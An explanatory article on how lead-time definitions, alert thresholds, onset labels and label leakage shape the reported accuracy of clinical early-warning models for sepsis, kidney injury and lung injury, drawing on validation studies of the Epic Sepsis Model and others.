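# How lead time affects the accuracy and safety of AI early-warning systems for sepsis, kidney injury and lung injury

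## Early-warning systems in hospitals and how their accuracy is scored

A hospital early-warning system is software that repeatedly estimates how likely a patient is to become seriously ill and alerts staff when the estimate passes a set level. Sepsis, acute kidney injury and acute lung injury are three common targets. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In acute kidney injury, the kidneys lose some of their ability to clear waste, usually over hours or days. In acute lung injury, inflammation keeps the lungs from passing enough oxygen into the blood.

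Staff often recognise kidney and lung injury late. Hourani, Jakubowska and Małyszko (2026), in *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time*, note that many episodes of kidney injury are recognised only at the second or third of three severity stages. Girard, Sadana and colleagues (2025), in *Acute respiratory distress syndrome*, cite a large international study in which clinicians recognised about half of mild cases of lung injury and about 80% of severe ones.

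Early-warning software is meant to give doctors more time to treat patients. A warning a day before the kidneys fail lets a doctor stop a harmful drug or correct low blood pressure, while a warning ten minutes before leaves almost no time to act. But earlier warnings are usually less reliable. Researchers also use "before" in several senses, and the choice changes the reported results a good deal.

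### From vital signs to an alert

Abnormal vital signs often appear a few hours to a few days before a patient deteriorates (Muralitharan, Nelson and colleagues, 2021, *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration*). Hospitals first used these signs in scores simple enough to add up by hand, such as the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) and the National Early Warning Score (NEWS). A nurse records heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation, temperature and alertness. Each measurement gets more points the further it is from normal, and a high total prompts a review.

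These sums describe the patient's current state but not whether it is getting better or worse. They also count each measurement separately, although a fast heart rate may mean something different in a patient with a fever. They remain standard practice. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), the main international guidance on sepsis, recommend that hospitals screen acutely ill, high-risk patients, with NEWS and MEWS among the preferred tools.

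Machine-learning systems replace the fixed points with a formula that a computer derives from the records of thousands of past patients. The formula can take in trends and combinations, and it can use laboratory results, drugs, procedures and doctors' orders as well as vital signs. Models for lung injury sometimes add chest X-rays or the pressure and flow traces from a ventilator.

For example, Hourani and colleagues built a model that predicts kidney injury in intensive care. Every six hours, it uses the previous 12 hours of data on 61 items, including blood pressure trends, urine output and creatinine (a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood), to estimate the chance that kidney injury will begin in a 24-hour window starting two hours later. The two-hour gap is there so that signs of an injury already under way do not affect the forecast. The designers chose the six-hour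 step partly to limit the burden on staff, who see at most two new scores per patient in a 12-hour shift. Other systems recalculate every hour or every 15 minutes.

An early-warning score can be recalculated often without using new measurements. In one study that Muralitharan and colleagues reviewed, staff on general wards took vital signs three times a day, while monitors in intensive care supplied them every ten minutes. On the ward, most recalculations would have used old vital signs.

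The last part is the alert threshold, the score at which the system notifies someone. The hospital usually sets it, and the same model can send few or many alerts depending on the threshold.

### The formal definitions of the three conditions

Scoring an alert as right or wrong requires a rule for deciding whether the illness followed. Researchers therefore apply formal criteria to the electronic record and treat the first moment the record meets them as the onset of the condition, though clinicians dispute how well that moment matches when the illness really began.

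*The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) gives the current definition of sepsis, which is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a disordered response to infection. In practice, a patient needs a suspected infection and a rise of at least 2 points on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives 0 to 4 points to each of six systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys). A platelet count that falls from normal to just under 100,000 per microlitre adds 2 points, as does a slight fall in blood pressure combined with a slight rise in bilirubin, a marker of liver trouble. Among hospital patients with suspected infection, a SOFA score of 2 or more is associated with a risk of death of about 10%.

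Researchers also need a definition of "suspected infection" that a computer can apply, and they usually look for a laboratory culture and antibiotics ordered close together. No gold-standard test for sepsis exists to check the result against. The older definition required infection plus two of four signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast pulse. Singer and colleagues rejected it because many hospital patients show those signs but never develop an infection, while one in eight intensive-care patients with infection and new organ failure in Australia and New Zealand did not show enough of them. *Updated Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 score* (Ryoo, 2025) describes a revision of the organ score with new cut-offs for several organs, so future studies may label somewhat different patients as septic.

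Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes (KDIGO), an international guideline body, grades acute kidney injury by creatinine and urine output. Merck Manuals' *Staging Criteria for Acute Kidney Injury (KDIGO 2012)* gives the stages as follows.

| Stage | Creatinine in the blood | Urine output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rise of 0.3 mg/dL, or 1.5–1.9 times baseline | Below 0.5 mL per kg of body weight per hour for 6–12 hours |
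| 2 | 2–2.9 times baseline | Below 0.5 mL/kg per hour for 12 hours |
| 3 | 3 times baseline, or a level of 4.0 mg/dL | Below 0.3 mL/kg per hour for 24 hours, or none for 12 hours |

Meeting the criterion in either column is sufficient, and a patient who starts dialysis counts as stage 3. The creatinine rule has time limits, so Hourani and colleagues compared each result with the lowest value of the previous 48 hours for the 0.3 mg/dL rise, and with the lowest of the previous seven days for the multiples. They could not apply the rule when the record held no earlier result. KDIGO's *Acute Kidney Injury* page describes a 2026 draft revision, the first major update since 2012, that adds markers of structural damage to the definition.

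**Acute lung injury** is the older and wider label. Girard and colleagues trace it to a 1994 consensus, which applied it to patients with a sudden onset, shadows on both lungs in a chest X-ray, no sign that heart failure was the cause, and a P/F ratio of 300 mm Hg or less. The P/F ratio is the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the gas the patient breathes, and 400 or more is normal on the SOFA score. The consensus classed patients at 200 or below as having acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS).

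The 2012 Berlin definition dropped the wider label and called the whole range ARDS, graded as mild, moderate or severe. It requires onset within a week of a known trigger or of new or worsening breathing trouble, shadows on both lungs that heart failure or excess fluid does not fully explain, and a low P/F ratio while a ventilator or tight mask maintains a minimum pressure in the lungs. A newer global definition, published in 2024, also includes patients on high-flow nasal oxygen, and it accepts a fingertip oxygen reading in place of an arterial blood sample and ultrasound in place of an X-ray. The same patient can therefore meet the newer definition earlier than the Berlin one, before going on a ventilator.

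### How to read the accuracy figures

Most studies lead with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who went on to develop the condition had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC measures discrimination, meaning how well the scores separate future cases from everyone else, across all possible thresholds.

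Ward staff work with one threshold, so other measures matter more to them than AUROC. The table below uses invented data for 1,000 patients, of whom 30 develop sepsis, and a model with an AUROC of roughly 0.86.

| | Develop sepsis | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 97 | 115 |
| No alert | 12 | 873 | 885 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases that trigger an alert, here 18 of 30, or 60%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that do not trigger one, here 873 of 970, or 90%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts followed by the condition, here 18 of 115, or about 16%. The number needed to evaluate is 1 divided by the PPV. In this example, staff must check between six and seven patients, on average, to find one who will develop sepsis.

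The low PPV comes from the rarity of the condition. The model makes a mistake on only a tenth of the healthy patients, but there are 970 of them, and a tenth of 970 is far more than 60% of 30. In general,

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

where prevalence is the share of patients who develop the condition. If 300 of the 1,000 patients developed sepsis, the same model at the same threshold would produce 180 correct alerts and 70 false ones, a PPV of 72%. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC would not move at all. That is why a paper can truthfully report an AUROC of 0.86 for a tool whose alerts are wrong five times out of six.

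Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but increases false alerts, and raising it does the reverse. If this model's threshold were lowered to catch 24 of the 30 cases instead of 18, false alerts would rise from 97 to roughly 235 and the PPV would drop to about 9%.

Alerts for kidney injury in intensive care can have a higher PPV because the condition is more common there. When Hourani and colleagues tested their model on patients from seven hospitals in the north-eastern United States, it had an AUROC of 0.82, a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 86%. Kidney injury followed within the forecast period after 14.2% of the predictions, so these figures imply a PPV of about 46%. That is nearly three times the PPV in the invented example, even though the AUROC is lower.

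### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model (ESM) appears throughout the research on sepsis alerts. Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health records, released the first version (v1) in 2018. It used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, and its inputs included antibiotic orders. Several hospitals that tested it independently found that it was poor at separating patients with sepsis from those without. The second version (v2), released in 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds together many small decision trees, and a hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Both versions give every emergency and admitted patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using v2, and more than 100 organisations were still using v1.

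*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed v2 in live use across 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The study counted each visit once and set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for v1 on the same patients. The PPV ranged from 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for v1, so v2 is clearly better but most of its alerts are still false.

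MetroHealth in Cleveland had the best AUROC, at 0.92, while Oregon Health & Science University in Portland reached 0.85. But Cleveland's PPV was lower, at 20% compared with Portland's 26%, because sepsis was less common in Cleveland, where it developed in 1.8% of visits, than in Portland, where it developed in 6.4%. If Cleveland had had Portland's sepsis rate and the same sensitivity and specificity, about half of its alerts would have been right.

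These results have two practical limits. Epic advises hospitals to disregard v2 scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so Wong and colleagues had to exclude between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The same score can also mean different things at different hospitals. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied Emory's setting could miss many of the patients that a locally chosen threshold would catch.

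## Three meanings of "hours in advance"

If a company says its software predicts sepsis 12 hours in advance, it may mean that researchers checked the scores exactly 12 hours before onset (the fixed lead time), that onset came within 12 hours after an alert (the look-ahead window), or that the typical alert came 12 hours before onset (the achieved lead time). The same model can perform well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

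### Definitions

Let t be the time of a prediction, which uses only data recorded up to t, and let T be the time of onset.

| Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Fixed lead time, L | Researchers score only the prediction made at t = T − L |
| Look-ahead window, h | An alert at t is correct if t < T ≤ t + h |
| Achieved lead time | T − a, where a is the time of the first alert and a comes before T |

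Researchers choose L and h, but the achieved lead time is a result that depends on both the model and the alert threshold.

Suppose a model recalculates its risk score every hour, and a patient meets the definition of sepsis at 20:00. The score crosses the alert threshold at 14:00 and stays above it. With a fixed lead time of 12 hours, only the 08:00 score matters, and it raised no alert, so the patient counts as a miss. With a look-ahead window of 12 hours, every score from 08:00 to 19:00 should have raised an alert, and six of the twelve did. The achieved lead time is six hours.

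Some designers also leave a gap, g, between the last data used and the start of the window, so that an alert is correct only if t + g < T ≤ t + g + h. In the kidney injury model from Hourani and colleagues described earlier, g is 2 and h is 24, so onset has to come between 2 and 26 hours after the last measurement. They describe the model as predicting kidney injury "up to 24 h in advance", but an onset 2.5 hours after the prediction counts the same as one 24 hours after it. In *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021) call the gap a lead window. They give the example of a doctor on a ward round who wants to know which patients will need attention tomorrow, and who therefore needs a 12-hour gap followed by a 12-hour window.

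Papers don't name these quantities consistently. Muralitharan and colleagues use "prediction window" for how far ahead a model predicts, while Lauritsen and colleagues use it for the period in which onset counts. *The impact of recency and adequacy of historical information on sepsis predictions* calls that period the "prediction horizon". Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, use "prediction horizon" for fixed lead times as well. *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* uses "lookahead time" for the achieved lead time.

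These different meanings make studies hard to combine. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* pooled 8 studies with lead times of up to 4 hours and 22 with longer ones. The average AUROC was higher for the longer lead times (0.926 against 0.894), but the review does not conclude that sepsis is easier to predict further ahead, because the ranges overlapped widely and the studies defined their windows differently.

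### Fixed lead time

With a fixed lead time, each patient supplies one prediction. The cases are largely the same people at every lead time, but the earlier the prediction, the more their scores look like everyone else's, so the AUROC normally falls. In one example from Muralitharan and colleagues, it was 0.88 at onset and 0.74 four hours earlier.

The PPV normally falls too, because the model catches fewer cases while the share of patients who develop the condition stays the same. In the earlier invented example, 30 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. If the model catches 18 of them close to onset but only 12 further ahead of it, and false alerts stay at 97, the PPV drops from 16% to 11%.

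Testing a model at a fixed lead time shows how early the patient record contains a usable signal, but no hospital could run alerts this way. Lauritsen and colleagues point out that the method depends on future information, since ward staff don't know that a patient is exactly 12 hours from sepsis. Researchers also have to invent an onset time for patients who never became ill.

Readers cannot convert a result for a fixed lead time into one for a window of the same length. Lauritsen and colleagues trained models for both tasks using 19,976 admissions from a Danish hospital. The best AUROC was 0.906 at exactly 12 hours before onset and 0.756 for onset within the next 12 hours. Do and colleagues found the opposite order when they applied a model trained on American patients to 40,132 intensive-care stays in Berlin. With a 6-hour horizon, its AUROC was 0.61 for the fixed lead time and 0.67 for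 the window.

### Look-ahead window

A longer look-ahead window can lower the AUROC and the sensitivity while raising the PPV. The table shows how, using invented numbers for a model that makes 1,000 predictions and raises 100 alerts. Only the window changes from row to row.

| Window | Predictions with onset inside the window | Of these, flagged by an alert | Sensitivity | PPV | PPV ÷ share of predictions with onset |
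|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 8 | 4 | 50% | 4% | 5.0 |
| 12 hours | 25 | 10 | 40% | 10% | 4.0 |
| 24 hours | 45 | 15 | 33% | 15% | 3.3 |

The PPV rises because an alert that was right at 4 hours is still right at 24, and some alerts that were wrong at 4 hours become right. Lengthening the window can therefore never lower the PPV for a given set of alerts. Sensitivity falls because the extra onsets are further away and harder to spot. The alerts flagged 6 of the 17 onsets between 4 and 12 hours, but only 5 of the 20 between 12 and 24 hours. The AUROC also tends to fall, because the distant onsets add predictions with lower scores to the group of cases.

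As in the earlier formula, the PPV rises when the condition is more common, and a longer window includes more onsets. As the window lengthens from 4 to 24 hours, sensitivity falls by a third, but the share of predictions with onset in the window rises from 0.8% to 4.5%. The last column of the table divides the PPV by this share to give the advantage over picking patients at random, which shrinks from 5 times to 3.3 times. Do and colleagues report PPVs adjusted in this way because raw ones are difficult to compare across windows. Wong and colleagues found the same reversal in live scores from the second version of the Epic model at all four of their health systems.

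The higher PPV at 24 hours helps only staff who can use a warning that sepsis may develop within a day. Of the 100 alerts, 15 would be useful to a team that responds by watching the patient more closely for a day, and 4 to a team that expects sepsis within four hours.

A prediction for a window also doesn't show when in that window the illness will begin. The model estimates P(T ≤ t + h), the probability of onset by the end of the window, given the data so far. Two patients with a 30% risk over 12 hours get the same score, even if one's risk is concentrated in the first hour and the other's late in the window. In *Dynamic Survival Analysis for Early Event Prediction* (2024), Yèche, Burger and colleagues trained a model to estimate the risk separately for each step of the window, so that alarms could favour patients in more immediate danger. They tested it on patients at risk of rapid deterioration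 in intensive care, with thresholds set so that 60% of alarms were correct. The share of events caught rose from 66.7% with a standard model to 70.3%, and the average warning did not get shorter.

### Achieved lead time

The achieved lead time is closest to what staff mean by an early warning. The length of the look-ahead window is only an upper limit on this lead time, and only if researchers ignore alerts from before the window. In *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019), alarms counted if they came up to eight hours before the event, and the first came an average of 2 hours and 32 minutes before it.

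The difference can be much larger. Valik, Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting sepsis onset using a machine learned causal probabilistic network algorithm*, tested the SepsisFinder model on 26,550 admissions to a Swedish university hospital. Its AUROC for sepsis within 48 hours was 0.950. At the threshold that caught 85% of cases, the median warning was 2 hours and the PPV was 9%. Most of these patients developed sepsis within four days of admission, often before their records held 48 hours of data. For sepsis that began later in the stay, the median warning was 18 hours, but the PPV at 85% sensitivity was only about 1%.

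Achieved lead time also leaves out the cases the system missed. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of the Epic model silently at three hospitals around Boston. Sepsis developed in 1,049 stays. The model flagged 650 of them before onset, with a median lead time of 2 hours, and a quarter of the 650 had 45 minutes or less. If the other 399 are counted as having zero lead time, the median for all 1,049 is at most 45 minutes.

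The same correction shrinks the longest median that Wong and colleagues report, 10.3 hours in Portland, which covers only the 60% of cases that the model caught. For the median across all cases to exceed 1.3 hours, half of all patients, or five-sixths of those caught, would need to have had more than 1.3 hours of warning. At most three-quarters of the caught patients did, so the median across all cases is at most 1.3 hours.

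Leaving out alerts that came after onset similarly lengthens the reported lead time. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* included these alerts when it evaluated the first version of the model at two county emergency departments in 2023, and it found a median lead time of 0 minutes. The middle 80% of alerts ran from 12 hours before onset to almost seven hours after it.

Hospitals can lengthen the achieved lead time without improving the model, simply by lowering the threshold. Valik and colleagues report three thresholds for SepsisFinder.

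| Sensitivity | PPV | Alerts | Mean achieved lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 1,798 | 5.1 hours |
| 42% | 20% | 5,576 | 5.6 hours |
| 85% | 9% | 24,006 | 7.3 hours |

A rising score crosses a low threshold before a high one, so lowering the threshold can only lengthen the warning for patients the system already caught. The average warning usually lengthens too, although it may not if the newly caught patients get short warnings. With Yèche and colleagues' standard model, the mean warning grew from 3.4 to 6.2 hours when they accepted a PPV of 60% instead of 80%. A system that raised an alert for every patient on arrival would catch every later case with the longest possible lead time, but it would not distinguish between patients.

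Some long lead times are coincidences. Suppose a system checked each patient once a day and raised an alert at random one time in ten. Among patients who developed sepsis on their eleventh day in hospital, it would have raised at least one earlier alert for 65%, and the first would have come, on average, just over six days before onset. If any earlier alert counted as a correct prediction, these figures would be the system's sensitivity and average lead time for those patients.

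Valik and colleagues make this objection to an earlier study of septic shock by Henry and colleagues, which counted a case as caught if the score had crossed the threshold at any time before onset. A substantial share of those patients had triggered the alert more than five days before sepsis, so the alert may have had nothing to do with the later illness. Valik and colleagues therefore accepted only alerts from the last 48 hours before onset. That limit removes the most implausible matches, though an alert 40 hours ahead can still be a coincidence.

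Lead time also depends on which event it is measured to. At the same 85% sensitivity, SepsisFinder's median warning was 2 hours before onset but 5.5 hours before the first antibiotics, because treatment often started after onset. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) also measures lead time up to the start of treatment. By this measure, a system will appear to warn earlier in a hospital that treats patients late. Early alerts can also make survival after the alert look longer even when nobody lives longer, a distortion known as lead-time bias.

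### Checking a claim

A reader told that a system "predicts sepsis 48 hours early" should ask which of the three quantities this means, what share of cases the system caught, and what its PPV was at the same threshold. If 48 hours is a fixed lead time, the sensitivity and PPV should come from scores 48 hours before onset. If it is a look-ahead window, most warnings may come much closer to onset, so the reader also needs the achieved lead time. If it is an achieved lead time, the reader needs to know whether it is a median or the best case, and how long before onset an alert could come and still count.

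Researchers also need to state the unit they used to calculate PPV. In the Boston hospitals, Tuttle and colleagues found a PPV of 14.5% when they counted each stay once, and about 4% when they counted individual predictions with an eight-hour window.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of the Epic model silently on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system in the north-eastern United States. At one threshold, it caught 82% of sepsis cases, and 11% of the visits it flagged were sepsis cases (the PPV). The median achieved lead time was 3.4 hours, and the middle half of the warnings ranged from 0.9 to 22.4 hours. At that threshold, staff would have had to check about one in five of all patients who came to the hospitals.

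## When illness is said to begin, and whether clinicians already knew

Every measure of lead time counts back from onset, the moment the record first meets the chosen definition. That moment can come hours after the patient fell ill, or after doctors started treatment. In the second case, an alert may come "before sepsis" without giving staff any new information.

### How a record produces an onset time

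According to *Improving Clinical Decision Support through Interpretable Machine Learning and Error Handling* (2023), the organisers of the 2019 PhysioNet challenge, a public competition to predict sepsis, worked out two times for each patient. The time of suspected infection, s, was the earlier of the first blood culture and the first intravenous antibiotic. Cultures had to follow antibiotics within 24 hours, or antibiotics had to follow cultures within 72, and the antibiotics had to continue for at least 72 hours. The time of organ damage, d, was when the SOFA score changed by two points within 24 hours. The patient counted as septic if

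s − 24 ≤ d ≤ s + 12 (in hours),

and onset was whichever of s and d came first.

Studies differ on when sepsis begins. Suppose a doctor takes cultures at 10:00 and starts antibiotics at 11:00, and a laboratory result at 16:00 completes a two-point rise in SOFA. The PhysioNet rule puts onset at 10:00. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, the Houston study of v1, defined onset as the time of the SOFA rise, which would be 16:00 for this patient. An alert at 13:00 would therefore be three hours late under the PhysioNet rule and three hours early under the Houston definition.

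Both rules also require doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. A septic patient whom nobody suspected of having sepsis is therefore not counted as a case, and an alert on that patient counts as false. Wong and colleagues list this among the limits of their study. For kidney injury, part of the delay is biological. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that creatinine can rise hours to days after the kidneys start to filter less.

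Some researchers have instead asked bedside doctors for their diagnoses. In *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction* (2019), doctors in a 22-bed intensive-care unit recorded a working diagnosis on a five-level scale, which gave labels for 620 patients, 200 of them with sepsis. The researchers compared these labels with computed Sepsis-3 labels by day, because the two differed in hourly timing. *Ensembling Neural Networks for Improved Prediction and Privacy in Early Diagnosis* (2022) describes a similar survey in which senior doctors marked a six-hour window whenever a diagnosis changed. The researchers took the middle of the window as the onset, so the label could be up to three hours early or late.

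### When clinicians would have started treatment

In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025), 153 clinicians at three US medical centres read short descriptions based on eight real cases of sepsis and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the onset time given by the Sepsis-3 label (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours).

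If that gap holds on the wards, a model that perfectly predicted Sepsis-3 onset four hours ahead would prompt antibiotics about three hours later than these clinicians advised. Staff who waited for the alert would treat patients later than they do now.

The survey probably overstates how early doctors act in practice. All eight patients had sepsis, and a clinician reading a case description in a survey about antibiotics may suspect infection sooner than one looking after a full ward. The survey doesn't show how many patients without sepsis the same clinicians would have treated. In the University of Michigan records described below, where sepsis was defined differently, the median antibiotic order came only 55 minutes before patients met the criteria, although a quarter came more than 11 hours before.

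### One model under three definitions

Dutta and colleagues scored one set of predictions against three definitions of sepsis: Sepsis-3, SEP-1 and the Adult Sepsis Event. They had trained v2 on Sepsis-3, using about 250,000 earlier visits to the same hospitals. SEP-1, which US regulators use to rate how well hospitals treat sepsis, still includes the older signs of inflammation. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for counting cases nationally, requires sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction.

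| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the onset time | Culture or antibiotics | Two or more signs of inflammation, with organ dysfunction | Culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction |
| Share of visits with sepsis | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| AUROC, per stay | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
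| PPV at a balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| PPV ÷ share of visits with sepsis | 3.9 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| Median achieved lead time | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The area under the precision–recall curve is roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity. A model that guessed at random would have an area equal to the share of visits with sepsis.

The median lead time was three times as long under SEP-1 as under the Adult Sepsis Event, even though the model's scores were identical. Positive predictive value was highest for Sepsis-3, mainly because the most patients meet that definition. Compared with random selection, the model did best on SEP-1, which it was not trained on. One likely reason is that SEP-1 onset requires both abnormal vital signs and abnormal organ function, so patients already look ill in the hours before it.

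### How a model can pick up a doctor's suspicion

Suppose a nurse notices at 14:00 that a patient has become confused. At 14:10 a doctor orders antibiotics, cultures and a test for lactate, an acid that builds up in the blood in severe sepsis. The hospital's software uses antibiotic orders as an input, so the order raises the patient's risk score and triggers an alert at 14:15. At 16:00 a low platelet count means the patient meets the definition of sepsis. A study that puts onset at 16:00 will record a correct prediction with a lead time of 1 hour 45 minutes, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis when the alert arrived.

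Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, call this label leakage. Yang and colleagues distinguish it from the usual kind of leakage, in which a model uses information that did not exist when it made the prediction, such as a discharge code. The antibiotic order in the example was already in the record at 14:15, so checking the time stamps would not reveal a problem. But a patient whom nobody suspects of having sepsis has no such order, and an early warning would be most useful for that patient.

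Developers can't fully solve this by removing orders from the inputs, because worried staff also measure vital signs more often. Yang and colleagues cite research on about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models used only administrative data and records of staff activity, without vital signs, laboratory results or clinical notes. These models performed nearly as well as published models that used the full record.

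Both the training and the inputs of the first Epic model exposed it to leakage. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who helped test the model there, says Epic trained it on cases billed as sepsis and set onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. He says the model learned to predict sepsis "at the time it was recognized by clinicians".

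### The first Epic model before and after treatment began

Kamran and colleagues tested how much of v1's accuracy came from the period after staff had acted. They used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis under a combination of the SEP-1 and Adult Sepsis Event criteria. The hospital ran v1 throughout, updating scores every 20 minutes and using an alert threshold of 6. They took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier in two steps.

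| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In one study of a sepsis model, researchers counted an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign of treatment. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Before any such order, the model was no better than chance at separating patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not.

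The AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers used only scores from before fluids were ordered, and to 0.53 when they used only scores from before blood cultures, which doctors tend to order when they strongly suspect an infection.

Part of the fall comes from having less data rather than from leakage. The median patient with sepsis had 22 orders on record at the first-order cut-off, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while v1's fell by 0.15. If the simple model's loss is the effect of predicting earlier with less data, roughly 0.06 of v1's loss is due to its use of clinicians' actions. This split is rough, but it suggests that v1 was weak before recognition for both reasons.

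An AUROC below 0.5 means that future cases tended to have slightly lower scores than other patients. The method probably contributed to this, because only the hours before the first order counted for cases, while the whole stay counted for patients who never had such an order, which gave them more time to have one high score.

The Houston study found the same weakness when v1 was sending live alerts in two emergency departments. Of 5,433 patients with sepsis, 2,253 had an alert, and half of those alerts came after onset, which is why the median lead time was 0 minutes. Staff treated the other 3,180 without any alert. The pop-up appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart, so the way the hospital delivered alerts may have caused some of the delay. Live alerts can also change which patients are counted as having sepsis. If an alert leads a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics,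 a patient whose organs are failing for another reason can meet the definition.

### The second Epic model

Wong and colleagues ran a similar test on v2. If a patient with sepsis had an antibiotic, lactate or culture order before meeting the Sepsis-3 criteria, they set the end point at the time of the earliest such order. Otherwise they used the Sepsis-3 time.

| Health system | AUROC before onset | AUROC before recognition | Median lead time to onset | Median lead time to recognition |
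|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.3 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 10.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.9 hours | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 4.2 hours | 3.2 hours |

The AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 anywhere, so v2 can separate many future cases from other patients before staff place an order. But in Oregon, the median warning time fell by two-thirds, and at least a quarter of the patients the model caught had essentially no warning before staff acted. Like the earlier lead times, these medians exclude the cases the model missed.

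Dutta and colleagues contrast their results with those from Michigan. Their model ran silently, so its alerts could not have influenced the orders. When they kept only predictions made before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, the AUROC didn't fall for Sepsis-3 or the Adult Sepsis Event, and it fell slightly for SEP-1.

The Sepsis-3 part of this result is weaker evidence for v2 than the SEP-1 part. In this study, Sepsis-3 onset was the time of the culture or antibiotics, so the standard test already left out nearly everything after those orders. SEP-1 is a fairer test because its onset time comes from signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction, and the small loss there supports v2.

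By contrast, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the analysis included only predictions made before the first lactate order. A lactate test was also the most common first sign of treatment at Michigan, occurring first in 47.1% of stays with sepsis.

But the area under the precision–recall curve also rose, from 0.24 to 0.38. A model that separates patients less well can still score higher on this measure if sepsis becomes more common in the group, so the cut-off probably also changed which patients the researchers were comparing. Doctors order lactate for people who look ill, and it is harder to pick out future sepsis among them than among all arriving patients. Without any cut-off, the same model had an AUROC of only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% of whom had sepsis. The fall to 0.75 may be due more to a sicker comparison group than to leakage.

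### Why the two versions differ

When Epic moved its sepsis model to boosted trees, it also switched the training label to Sepsis-3, as a spokesperson confirmed in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. At the same time, it began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients, according to documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

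No study has separated the effects of these changes. Local training can't be the whole explanation, because Tuttle and colleagues tested v2 without it and still found an AUROC of 0.86 before onset. The inputs to v2 still include clinicians' actions, in the form of medication and procedure records, and its new label depends on cultures and antibiotics. Leakage therefore remains possible, though the tests before recognition suggest that the model depends on it much less.

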